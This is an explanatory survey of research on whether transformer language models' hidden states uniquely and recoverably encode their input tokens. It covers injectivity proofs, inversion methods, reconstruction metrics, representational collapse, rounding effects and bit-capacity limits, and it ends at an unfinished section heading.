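# How accurately transformer language models represent their input tokens, and whether accuracy grows with model size

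## What it means for a model to represent a token accurately

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece, or token, at a time. It turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, revises those lists over many rounds of computation, and uses the final list for the last token to predict the next one. Researchers have asked how much of the original text can be recovered from those numbers, and whether larger models keep more of it. Their answers range from "everything" to "not very much". Much of the disagreement comes from the word "accurately", which has several meanings in this literature that need to be distinguished before the results can be compared.

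### From text to hidden states

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The vocabulary of Llama 3.1, a model family from Meta, has about 128,000 entries (Jurafsky and Martin 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*, chapter on transformers). Each token has an index that identifies its row in the embedding matrix, a table with one row for every entry in the vocabulary. That row is the token's embedding, a vector of d numbers, where d is the model's width. Many models add a second vector that encodes the token's position, so that "sky" in second place starts out with a different vector from "sky" in fifth place. Others introduce position later.

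The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things at every position. The attention step computes a weighted sum over positions,

a_i = Σ α_ij v_j, summing over all j ≤ i,

where v_j is a linear transformation of the vector at position j, and the weights α_ij are positive and add up to 1. A weight is large when a "query" vector computed at position i lines up with a "key" vector computed at position j. (Real models run many of these sums side by side and combine them.) After attention comes a small feedforward network, which works on each position separately.

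The layer adds the result of each step to the vector that the step worked on, which is called a residual connection. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. A hidden state is the vector for one position after a given layer, and it has d components at every layer.

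This architecture handles a position's own token differently from tokens at other positions. The model adds the embedding of the token at position i directly to the state at position i, where it stays unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. A token at another position can reach that state only through attention, which transforms it, weights it and mixes it with other tokens.

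### Which positions can influence which

The restriction j ≤ i in the sum above makes attention causal. During training, a model predicts each token from the tokens before it, which would be pointless if it could see later tokens. So the software sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero.

A hidden state's self token is the token at the same position, and its non-self tokens are the tokens at all other positions. In "The sky is blue", with each word counted as one token, the hidden state at the second position has "sky" as its self token and "The", "is" and "blue" as its non-self tokens.

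| Hidden state at | Self token | Non-self tokens that can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| The | The | none |
| sky | sky | The |
| is | is | The, sky |
| blue | blue | The, sky, is |

Self recovery means recovering "sky" from the state at "sky". Non-self recovery means recovering it from the state at another position. The table shows that only the states at "is" and "blue" are candidates, because "sky" has no effect on the state at "The". Non-self recovery is impossible for "blue", because no position comes after it.

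This test is informative when it hides the states of the early tokens and uses the later tokens' states to recover those tokens. On the web page *Information between tokens*, Badger ran it in the other direction, giving "The sky is blue" to Llama 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, keeping only the first layer's states at the first two positions, and searching for an input that would reproduce them. The search returned "The sky" followed by junk. As Badger points out, this result is not evidence that the model fails to share information between tokens, because those two states could not have contained anything about "is" or "blue".

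So a result about recovering "the input" is hard to interpret without knowing which states the investigator had. If the states at all positions were available, each token can be recovered from its own state, even if no information moved between positions. Every token except the last is a non-self token when the investigator had only the last-token state (the state at the final position of the input).

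### Different states, searchable states, readable states

In the weakest sense, a model represents its inputs accurately if different inputs give different hidden states, meaning that the function from inputs to hidden states is injective. Some individual parts of a transformer are not injective. Layer normalisation, for instance, rescales a vector to mean zero and standard deviation one. In its textbook form, it maps both (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) to roughly (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so the original vector cannot be recovered from the output. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, accordingly grants that transformers are not invertible over arbitrary vectors.

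But the inputs people care about are token sequences, and there are finitely many of those up to any given length. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) points out that the model maps this finite set into a continuous, high-dimensional space, so no counting argument forces two prompts to produce the same state. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that under standard conditions the probability of such a collision is zero, even for the last-token state alone. Badger likewise expects practically every model and dataset in use to pass. Passing is therefore not very surprising, and it doesn't show how to recover the text from the state.

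One way to recover the input tokens from a model's states is to search, using the model itself to check guesses. Nikolaou and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, and the true input "a b". The searcher has the states at both positions. For the first position, the searcher runs the model on a, b and c separately and finds that a produces the observed state. For the second, the searcher runs "a a", "a b" and "a c" and finds that "a b" matches. With T tokens and a vocabulary of size V, this takes at most T × V trials, and clever guessing greatly reduces that number.

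The procedure needs the state at every position. With only the last state, a searcher has no correct prefix to build on and may have to try up to V^T whole inputs, which is about 10^102 for 20 tokens and a 128,000-token vocabulary. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that the last-token state corresponds to a single input, but they leave an efficient algorithm for finding it to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) also distinguishes between whether the states determine an input and whether someone can compute it efficiently.

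The most demanding meaning is that a decoder can read the text off the state directly, with no guessing and checking. In the method of Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, a small trained network converts one last-token state into a form that a second language model accepts as input, and the second model then writes out its reconstruction. Success here depends on the reader as well as on the state. A good language model will guess "blue" after "The sky is" without consulting any state at all, which is why Zhao and colleagues also trained on mismatched pairs of states and texts, to see how far guessing alone would go. (Not far.)

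### A toy model that passes one test and fails another

Here is a small invented case. Keep the vocabulary a, b, c, and give the tokens the values 1, 2 and 3. Suppose the model has width 1, so that a hidden state is a single number, and suppose the state at the second position is the second token's value plus one thousandth of the first token's. That is a caricature of the residual connection at full strength with a faint contribution from attention. The nine possible two-token inputs give these last-token states:

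| | second token a | second token b | second token c |
|---|---|---|---|
| first token a | 1.001 | 2.001 | 3.001 |
| first token b | 1.002 | 2.002 | 3.002 |
| first token c | 1.003 | 2.003 | 3.003 |

All nine states are different, so the model is injective. A search can also recover the input behind 2.001 by running the model on all nine inputs and finding the one that gives that state. A decoder that treats any difference smaller than 0.01 as noise reads the same states as 1.00, 2.00 or 3.00. It identifies the second token correctly every time but can only guess the first, with a one-in-three chance of being right.

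A better decoder could multiply every value by a thousand and read the first token correctly. Any decoder's failure is therefore hard to interpret, because it depends on both the state and the decoder. Searching for the token is easier in one respect, since checking for equality doesn't require knowing what the third decimal place represents.

Nor is faintness the only obstacle. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use the example of encrypted messages, which contain the sender's plans in full and are worthless to an interceptor without the computing power to break the cipher. Their remedy is to define information relative to a family 𝒱 of permitted predictors:

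I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y | X).

H_𝒱(Y) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in 𝒱 can reach when predicting Y without seeing X, and H_𝒱(Y | X) is the lowest it can reach after seeing X. The difference between them is Shannon's mutual information if 𝒱 contains every possible function, but it can be close to zero for the same X and Y if 𝒱 contains only weak predictors. When X is the hidden states and Y is the input text, the unrestricted version corresponds to whether the map from text to hidden states is injective, and the restricted version corresponds to how much of the text a decoder in 𝒱 can recover.

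The two camps in this literature mostly disagree about which version to call accurate. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that the information is present even when a probe or an inversion method fails to recover it. Badger calls a model invertible only if someone can feasibly find the inverse, and sets the limit at about 96 hours on a V100 graphics processor, while admitting that feasibility is "in the eye of the beholder". Both views are compatible with the table above.

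### Scoring an imperfect reconstruction

A reconstruction can be partly correct, whereas injectivity either holds or does not. Token accuracy is the share of positions at which the recovered token equals the original. Badger excludes padding, the filler tokens that bring short inputs up to a common length. Exact match is the share of inputs recovered correctly at every position, so a single input scores either 1 or 0.

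ROUGE-1 was designed to evaluate automatic summaries. It counts the words that two texts share, regardless of order, with each word counted as many times as it occurs in both. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, defined it as recall, which is this count divided by the length of the original. Zhao and colleagues use an F-measure, which combines recall with precision (the same count divided by the length of the reconstruction). Recall, precision and the F-measure are equal when the two texts have the same length.

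Badger's page supplies a good specimen. The input was "Mario the idea versus Mario the man", the model was an untrained network in the shape of Llama 7B, and a search that worked from its first attention step, with the first position's output hidden, gave this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mario | the | idea | versus | Mario | the | man |
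| Recovered | Mario | man | the | the | Mario | man | idea |

If each word counts as one token, only positions 1 and 5 are correct, so token accuracy is 2/7, or 29%. Exact match is 0. ROUGE-1 is 6/7, or 0.86, because the two texts share "Mario" twice, "the" twice, "idea" once and "man" once, and only "versus" is missing.

ROUGE-1 and token accuracy can differ even more. Lin's examples include "police killed the gunman" and "the gunman police killed", a pair with a ROUGE-1 of 1 and a token accuracy of 0. Token accuracy can also be unreasonably harsh. A reconstruction that drops the first word and gets the rest right may score 0, because every remaining word is one place early. Exact match falls quickly with length. If a method got each token right 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would recover 60% of 10-token inputs perfectly and 36% of 20-token inputs. A ROUGE-1 of 0.5,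 a token accuracy of 50% and an exact match of 50% represent very different levels of accuracy, so scores from studies that use different metrics can't be compared directly.

### Why the last-token state gets so much attention

To predict the next token, a transformer multiplies the final layer's state at the last position by a matrix with one column per vocabulary entry, then converts the resulting scores into probabilities. This calculation uses no other final-layer state, so earlier tokens can affect the prediction only through this one vector.

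The vector does not necessarily need to hold the whole text. Badger argues that predicting the next token usually takes only a handful of the earlier ones, so training does little to make a model store the rest in the last state. The other tokens remain available because their own positions still have states at every layer, which attention can read when the model processes the next token. Jurafsky and Martin add that the residual stream tends to represent the current token in the early layers and the following token in the highest ones, which suggests that even the current token may become harder to read near the top.

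A search system that uses text embeddings splits documents into chunks and converts each chunk into one vector, often a last-token state. It converts the query in the same way and returns the chunks whose vectors are closest to the query's in direction. The comparison uses only the vectors and cannot go back to the text, so if a name in the middle of a chunk has left no usable trace in the chunk's vector, a query for that name has nothing to match.

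### What "larger" can mean

Model size usually means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. But a hidden state does not have as many components as the model has parameters. It has d. Jurafsky and Martin give a rough formula for the parameter count, leaving out the embeddings,

N ≈ 12 × L × d²,

where L is the depth, meaning the number of layers. GPT-3, with 96 layers and a width of 12,288, comes out at about 175 billion. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. It has 2.3 times GPT-3's parameters and only a third more room in each hidden state.

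Width also grows more slowly than parameter count within a model family. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model has ten times the parameters of the 7-billion-parameter model but only twice the width, 8,192 compared with 4,096. By the formula, doubling the width multiplies the parameter count by four, and the remaining factor of two and a half comes from depth. If a designer scales depth and width in proportion, N grows as the cube of d, so doubling the width takes eight times the parameters.

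Width and depth may affect accuracy differently. Elhage and colleagues compare the dimensions of the residual stream to memory or bandwidth, and by that analogy a wider model has more space for tokens from other positions. Extra depth gives attention more chances to move a token to other positions, but it also gives the layers more chances to overwrite it. The question about size is therefore whether recovery improves as N, d or L increases while the input length, the layer examined and the recovery method stay fixed. Released models seldom allow this comparison, because a larger model often also differs from a smaller one in its training data or vocabulary. Studies with trained decoders must also account for the size of the decoder.

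## Proofs that different inputs give different hidden states

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that a decoder-only (causal) transformer almost surely gives every prompt a different last-token state. This result is stronger than it may look because that state is a single fixed-width vector, and information about earlier tokens can reach it only through attention.

### The theorem

Write r(s; θ) for the last-token state after the final layer, where s is the prompt and θ is the list of all the model's parameters. Suppose that prompts have at most K tokens, that the parameters start at random values from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, and that training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one over the random starting values,

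s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for all prompts s and s′ of up to K tokens. (The model also needs a width of at least 4 and at least one attention head per layer, which every real model has.)

An earlier theorem by Sutter and colleagues covers only untrained models and the full set of states. It guarantees that if two prompts differ at some position, their states at that position differ, so it covers self tokens. The newer theorem also covers non-self tokens and still holds after training.

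The proofs treat the state as a function of the parameters, with the prompts held fixed. In the toy model from the previous section, the state is the second token's value plus one thousandth of the first's. If we replace the one thousandth with an adjustable weight w, the input "a c" gives 3 + w and "b a" gives 1 + 2w, so their states are equal only if w is 2. Checking every pair of the nine inputs shows that all nine states differ unless w is −2, −1, −½, 0, ½, 1 or 2. If we draw w from a normal distribution, the probability of getting one of these seven values is zero.

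A real model has billions of parameters, so its bad settings can form curves and surfaces as well as points. The proof has to show that these settings have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume in parameter space, just as a curve takes up no area on a sheet of paper.

### Why almost every parameter setting separates two prompts

Fix two different prompts and define

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²,

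the squared distance between their last-token states. A collision is a θ at which h is zero.

Nikolaou and colleagues first show that h is real-analytic, which means that near any point it equals a convergent power series. They do this by checking each part of the transformer. Embeddings and matrix products are polynomials. Softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, consists of exponentials and division by a positive sum. Layer normalisation divides by the square root of the variance plus a small positive constant, so it never divides by zero. Common activation functions, the nonlinear functions inside the feedforward network, are also analytic. Sums, products and compositions of analytic functions are analytic, as are quotients whose denominator is never zero, and a transformer is built from these operations.

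An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, so it cannot be zero throughout one region and non-zero in another. Functions with corners can break this rule. For example, ReLU, an older activation function equal to the larger of x and 0, is zero for every negative x and positive for every positive x.

It remains to show that h is not zero everywhere, which takes only one θ with h(θ) > 0, however artificial. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, we can choose a θ that sets all the weights in the layers to zero. The residual connections then carry the last token's embedding and position vector unchanged through every layer, so the two hidden states differ as long as those vectors do.

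If the prompts have the same length and the same last token, find the first position at which they differ. Set one attention head in the first layer so that the last position gives almost all its weight to that position, and have the head copy a component that one of the two tokens has in its embedding and the other lacks. The later layers, with zero weights, pass the difference on. (The construction needs three perpendicular vectors that are also perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1), so that layer normalisation's subtraction of the mean leaves them alone. Hence the minimum width of 4.)

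The set of collisions for any one pair of prompts therefore has measure zero. There are only finitely many pairs, and a finite union of measure-zero sets has measure zero.

This argument relies on very little about how attention behaves in a trained model. It requires only that an early token affects a later hidden state under at least one parameter setting, even one that no training run would produce.

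### Why training does not undo it

Random starting values avoid the bad settings, but training moves the parameters a long way, and it might conceivably push them in. Each step of gradient descent applies a map to the parameters,

φ(θ) = θ − η∇L(θ),

in which η is the step size and L the loss that training reduces. The danger is that φ might flatten a region that has volume onto a set that has none. The determinant of the map's derivative matrix measures how φ changes volumes locally, and flattening requires it to be zero.

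This determinant is also an analytic function of θ, so the same either-or applies, and again one good point is enough. Nikolaou and colleagues use the point where all parameters are zero. There the matrix of second derivatives of L has d eigenvalues equal to ‖u‖, d equal to −‖u‖, and zeros for the rest, where u is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary minus the training target. The determinant is therefore

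(1 − η²‖u‖²)^d,

which is positive because ‖u‖ is always below 1 and so is η. Outside a measure-zero set, then, a step can stretch or bend the parameter space but cannot flatten it. If the parameters had a continuous distribution before the step, they have one after it, and by repetition after any finite number of steps. The argument works for any choice of training batches, even a malicious one.

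In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, Mikael von Strauss extends the result to the last-token states of all layers at once and to other smooth optimisers, including Adam, a standard choice for language models. The extension does not cover gradient clipping (capping the size of an update) or low-precision updates, both common in practice.

### Searching released models for collisions

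Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions directly. They sampled 100,000 prompts from English Wikipedia, two large collections of mostly web text and a collection of Python code, and compared the last-token states of all pairs, about 5 billion. The tests covered six model families: GPT-2 and Gemma-3 in three sizes each, and single models from Llama-3.1, Mistral, Phi-4 and TinyStories. Stored numbers have limited precision, so they set a threshold of 10⁻⁶ on the distance between two states, and backed it with a component-by-component equality check. No pair collided at any layer. These were the smallest distances in four of the models:

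| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The smallest entry is a thousand times the threshold. Distances also grew with depth in all three sizes of GPT-2 (Small, Medium and Large) and all three of Gemma-3 (1, 4 and 12 billion parameters). In Gemma-3 they grew with model size as well, but Nikolaou and colleagues report no such trend for GPT-2.

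The Gemma-3 trend does not show that larger models represent their input more accurately, because raw distance is a poor measure of accuracy. Hidden states get longer as they pass through the layers, which pushes them apart even if their directions stay the same. Distance also grows with the width of the state. If each component differs by the same amount, doubling the width multiplies the distance by about 1.4. Von Strauss divided the distances by the average length of the states at each layer, in Llama-3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen models of 0.5 to 3 billion. The resulting distances were roughly constant across layers and model sizes, but were larger in the Llama models than in the Qwen models.

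Which tokens differ within a pair also matters. Two randomly sampled texts usually differ almost everywhere, often including the last token, so their last-token states could be far apart even if attention carried very little information. A second, larger test has the same weakness. Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every vocabulary token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs of results. That is ten times the number of pairs that can be formed from Gemma-3's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, so the comparisons were between continuations of the same prompt. These pairs differ only in the last token, which the residual connection carries directly into the state being compared.

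A smaller experiment gives better evidence about whether a token's hidden state reflects the other tokens in the input. The researchers added the same ending, "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", to 10,000 Wikipedia passages of 50 tokens each. All the prompts then have the same last token and the same obvious continuation, so any difference between their last-token states must come from the Wikipedia passages. The smallest distance between any two of these states was 0.046 after the first layer and 6.227 after the last in Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.012 and 3.494 in Mistral-7B. The last token's state therefore does carry some information about the earlier passage. However, the passages differed in most of their 50 tokens, and changing just one token would be a harder test.

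### Conditions that real models do not quite meet

The assumption that activation functions are smooth is the easiest to defend. Nikolaou and colleagues looked up 18 well-known models, including Llama-3, Qwen-3 and DeepSeek-V3, and all 18 use analytic activation functions. But other parts of a model may not be analytic. Several of the 18, including DeepSeek-V3, are mixtures of experts, which send each token to only a few subnetworks. A tiny change in the parameters can switch a token from one subnetwork to another, which can make the output jump, and a function with jumps is not analytic.

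The proof also depends on how the model encodes position. Its formal model adds a learned position vector to each embedding, as GPT-2 does, and the proof uses those vectors to separate prompts of different lengths. Llama and Mistral instead use rotary encodings, which rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position. This changes the attention weights but not the values that attention averages. If a prompt consists of one repeated token, every position supplies the same value vector, and any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector. The same holds at every later layer, so in these models "a", "a a" and "a a a" have exactly the same last-token state for every possible setting of the parameters.

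As von Strauss states it, the layer-by-layer form of the theorem is that either some pair of prompts collides at every parameter setting or almost no setting has any collisions, which allows for this case. In practice, the collision is easy to avoid. Llama's tokenizer by default puts a special start token before every prompt, and that token supplies a different value.

The assumption of real-number arithmetic is less realistic. A computer stores each parameter with a limited number of digits, so a model's possible settings form a finite grid, which has measure zero. A theorem that holds outside a measure-zero set therefore gives no strict guarantee about any model on a computer. Von Strauss makes the same point about training, where rounding breaks the condition on each update. If w in the toy model had to be a multiple of ½ between −2 and 2, seven of the nine permitted values would be bad.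 Real grids are much finer and have billions of dimensions, so exact coincidences should be rare, but the evidence for this comes from the collision tests, not the proof.

Finally, the theorem gives no minimum distance between hidden states. The toy model is injective with either w = 0.3 or w = 10⁻¹², but the first value keeps all the states at least 0.3 apart and the second keeps some of them only 10⁻¹² apart.

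### Prompts whose states converge

In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem that seems to contradict the claim that different inputs give different hidden states. If two sequences are identical except that the second repeats the last token once more, their last-token states become arbitrarily close as the sequences get longer. The paper calls this effect representational collapse.

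The proof compares the two states after one layer. Both final positions hold the same token, so the residual connection contributes the same vector to each, and any difference must come from attention. That difference is at most the total change in the attention weights on the tokens that the sequences share, plus the weight on the one extra token. Because attention scores are bounded, each token's share of the weight shrinks towards zero as the sequences grow, and so do both of these quantities. The same argument then applies to the next layer. The proof needs the repeated token because the residual connection could keep the states apart if the last tokens differed. Collapse therefore means that the final state loses information about tokens other than its own.

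If a start token with value 0 comes before n tokens with value 1, and attention weights them all equally, the average is n/(n + 1), which is different for every n. For 50 ones it is 0.98039, and for 51 it is 0.98077. But language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only multiples of 1/256 between ½ and 1, so both of these averages round to 251/256. The averages for 10 and 11 ones still differ after rounding, at 233/256 and 235/256.

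Barbero and colleagues found this pattern in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. They asked it to count the ones in a string of ones, added another one to the string, and measured how much the final layer's state changed. The change shrank as the string grew, and at around 50 digits it was close to the limit of machine precision. It shrank more slowly when the string was made of random digits. In a separate test, where the model had to copy a string of ones, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

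"Transformers need glasses!" also tested the behaviour of Gemini 1.5, then one of Google's leading models. When given a long run of ones followed by a zero and asked for the last digit, the model began to answer "one" once the sequence reached about 300 digits. It did much better when the zero came first and the question was about the first digit. Warning it that the answer might not be a one helped, and so did alternating the ones with zeros. On counting tasks, it often answered "100" for strings of about 100 items or more. Gemini's hidden states are not public, so the experiment cannot show whether the states for different inputs had become identical or the model failed to use a remaining difference. The effect of the warning suggests that at least part of the problem was which tokens the model attended to.

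The proof of collapse also has a weakness. It assumes that the influence of position fades to nothing with distance, which isn't always true of rotary encodings. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments instead. In an untrained one-layer model of width 64, the states converged under all four ways of handling position that they tried.

The two theorems are compatible because they concern different quantities. Nikolaou and colleagues fix a maximum length K and show that the smallest distance between states is above zero. Barbero and colleagues let the length grow and show that, for certain pairs, the distance tends to zero. Both can hold, as in the sequence 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, …, where every term is above zero but the terms tend to zero. The collision tests don't contradict collapse either, since ordinary text seldom contains long runs of one token. In GPT-2 Small and Gemma-3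 1B, the smallest distance rose with prompt length at first and then levelled off. The closest pairs that Nikolaou and colleagues inspected do resemble the collapsing ones: they were nearly identical pieces of code, one of which had extra newline tokens at the end.

### Rounding the states and rounding the weights

How coarse must rounding be before states that differ become the same? von Strauss gives a simple condition. Suppose the closest two states are a distance m apart and a computer rounds each of their d components to the nearest multiple of δ. No component moves by more than δ/2, so no state moves by more than √d × δ/2, and two states can meet only if their movements together cover the gap. Rounding is therefore safe whenever

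δ < m/√d.

For Llama-3.1-8B, which has a width of 4,096, a rounding step smaller than m/64 is enough to keep the states distinct. They can easily remain distinct under coarser rounding too, since two states collide only if they round to the same value in every component.

von Strauss then rounded the last-token states of Llama and Qwen models on up to 100,000 texts. The models ran in bfloat16, and at that precision no two states were identical. Nor were any after rounding each component to 8 bits, which leaves about 256 possible values. At 4 bits, or about 16 values, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, mostly in the deeper layers. That is a tiny fraction of the billions of possible pairs, but each one is a pair of different texts that no decoder, however good, could tell apart from the rounded state. The rounding was also crude: one scale for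 a whole layer, set by the largest component in it, so a single outlier could make the steps coarse for everything else.

Companies that compress models to run them more cheaply often round the weights and compute the states at higher precision, which is a different operation. A model with rounded weights is just another point in parameter space, and its states can still take many values. The 2026 version of the paper by Nikolaou and colleagues includes tests of this kind, and they found no collisions with either 8-bit or 4-bit weights. The smallest final-layer distances were larger than in the uncompressed models:

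| Model | 32-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.274 | 6.597 | 2.281 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.136 | 2.692 | 1.748 |
| Phi-4-mini | 8.780 | 20.956 | 18.368 |

Nikolaou and colleagues describe this as more than a doubling, which is true of the 8-bit models but not of Llama or Mistral at 4 bits. They take it as a sign that the representation space stays intact. That may be too generous, since rounding errors could push states apart without adding any information about the prompt, and they did not adjust the distances for the length of the states. (The 32-bit figures for Llama and Mistral also differ from those in their main test, a reminder that a minimum depends heavily on which prompts are in the sample.)

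The same tests allow a rough comparison by model size at 4 bits. In Llama-3.1, the smallest final-layer distance rose from 2.281 in the 8-billion-parameter model to 3.975 in the 70-billion-parameter one. In the Phi-4 family, it fell from 18.368 in the mini model to 8.759 in the 14-billion-parameter one.

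## Limits on what one vector and one attention layer can carry

The injectivity theorem assumes real-number arithmetic, so it puts no limit on how many prompts can have distinct hidden states. A computer stores each component of a state in a fixed number of bits, so only finitely many states are possible. No model of a given width can have distinct states for more prompts than that number, however it was trained.

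### Measuring information in bits

Entropy is a measure of uncertainty. If a token X has the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)).

If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy H(X) is 3 bits, and three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the token. If one token has probability ½ and two others have probability ¼ each, H(X) is 1.5 bits. Asking about the most likely token first identifies the token in one question half the time and two otherwise, which averages 1.5 questions. Entropy is highest, at log₂ V bits, when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely.

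The mutual information between X and a state S is the amount of uncertainty that S removes:

I(X; S) = H(X) − H(X | S).

H(X | S) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who has seen S and has unlimited computing power. In the earlier toy model, with three tokens and nine possible inputs, the input has an entropy of log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The exact state removes all of this uncertainty, but rounding the state to a whole number reduces the amount removed to 1.58 bits, the second token's share. The uncertainty a state removes, I(X; S), is at most the state's own entropy, H(S).

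### Counting the states

A state of d components with b bits each can take at most 2^(bd) values, so its entropy is at most bd bits. There are V^T possible sequences of T tokens. Each can have its own state only if V^T ≤ 2^(bd), which means

T ≤ bd / log₂ V.

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) gives this bound for a model's input vectors, and the same count applies to hidden states.

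Llama-3.1-8B has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. At 16 bits per component, one of its states has 65,536 bits. Identifying a token drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary takes log₂ 128,256, or about 16.97, bits. One state can therefore distinguish all sequences of such tokens only up to a length of about 3,860.

The self token needs only 17 of those 65,536 bits, so limited capacity never prevents its recovery. The limit matters for non-self tokens, especially in the last-token state, which may have to represent thousands of them.

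Injectivity must eventually fail on a real computer, because each state holds a finite number of bits. Llama 3.2 1B stores a state as 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits, and it accepts prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Distinguishing all prompts of that length would take about 2.2 million bits, so a huge number of them must share a last-token state.

### How much ordinary text would fit

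Most of those 128,000-token prompts are gibberish. Ordinary text is much more predictable, so it takes fewer bits per token. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, estimated how many by running Llama-3.3-70B over 925 stories from Reddit. They averaged the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, and got 2.56 nats, or 3.7 bits, per token. At that rate, 65,536 bits would be enough for about 17,700 tokens of fiction.

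Zhong and colleagues found that the estimate is lower for children's stories and higher for poetry. It is an upper bound on the true entropy, because an imperfect predictor makes text look less predictable than it is. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found that the bits needed per character of web text were still falling after about 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of levelling off.

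Larger models give lower estimates. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) cites 0.54 bits per byte for Llama 3.1 405B on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. According to Scheibner and colleagues, the Llama 3.2 1B tokenizer averages 4.79 characters per token on web text. If the Pile is similar and each character takes one byte, 0.54 bits per byte comes to 2.6 bits per token, and the ceiling rises to about 25,000 tokens.

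To reach any of these figures, the state would have to work like a perfectly compressed file. The decoder would also have to predict text as well as the model used for the estimate, because the state would contain only what such a model could not predict.

Even with the extra room, Llama 3.2 1B is not injective on ordinary texts of its full length, 128,000 tokens. It could give each such text a different state only if the entropy of text were below 0.26 bits per token, a tenth of the lowest estimate above.

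### Why 16 bits are worth fewer

A bfloat16 number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. The exponent sets the number's scale as a power of two, and the mantissa gives its digits. Eight exponent bits cover a very wide range of scales, but the components of a hidden state mostly fall within a narrow range, so most exponents rarely occur.

*LCT* (2026), a paper on compressing the numbers used in training, calculates that values drawn from a standard normal distribution and rounded to bfloat16 have an entropy of 10.46 bits, though each takes 16 bits to store. The exponent accounts for only 2.55 bits of that entropy. Measurements on real models give similar results. In the activations (the numbers a network computes as it runs) that *LCT* examined, the exponent's entropy ranged from 0.63 to 3.91 bits. *LEXI* (2026) reports at most about 3 bits for the small model Jamba-tiny-dev,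 with the mantissa using all seven of its bits. Jamba combines attention with another kind of layer, so the figures for a pure transformer may differ somewhat.

The entropy of a whole state is at most the sum of the entropies of its components. If each component has 10.46 bits, a state of width 4,096 has at most about 42,900, and the ceilings fall by a third:

| Kind of token | Bits per token | Ceiling at 16 bits per component | Ceiling at 10.46 bits per component |
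|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 16.97 | 3,860 | 2,530 |
| Fiction, Llama-3.3-70B estimate | 3.69 | 17,700 | 11,600 |
| Mixed text, Llama 3.1 405B estimate | 2.59 | 25,300 | 16,600 |

Correlations between components would lower the ceilings further.

Rounding errors may make the last bits of each component unreliable too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces such errors to the order in which rounded numbers are added, which can change the result. Between 1 and 2, for example, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 1/128. Adding 1/256 to 1 twice gives 1, because each sum rounds back down, but adding the two small numbers first gives 1 + 1/128. Graphics processors may change the order of addition when they process a different number of prompts together, so the same prompt can give slightly different states.

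For every bit per component lost to such noise, a state of width 4,096 would lose another 4,096 bits, enough for about 240 arbitrary tokens. But the loss may be small in practice. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports, in agreement with an earlier study, that the states at prompt positions hardly changed with the number of prompts processed together.

### Later layers cannot restore what is gone

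A transformer computes each layer's states from the states of the layer before, without consulting the text again. Calculations of this kind obey the data-processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

If the inputs "a b" and "c b" gave exactly the same states at both positions after some layer, every later layer would also compute the same states for them, and the model would produce the same output for both inputs.

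The inequality applies jointly to all the states that feed into a calculation, so a single position can still gain information from one layer to the next. In "The sky is blue", the state at "blue" might contain nothing about "sky" after one layer and much more after the next, because attention has copied the information from another position. But if the word "sky" can no longer be determined from all four states together, no later layer can recover it.

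A decoder is one more step in the same chain, so its output cannot contain more information about the text than the state does.

A token can still become easier to read in later layers. Usable information, as Xu and colleagues define it, depends on what a decoder can compute. The data processing inequality does not hold for it, so it can increase from one layer to the next.

### From missing bits to wrong tokens

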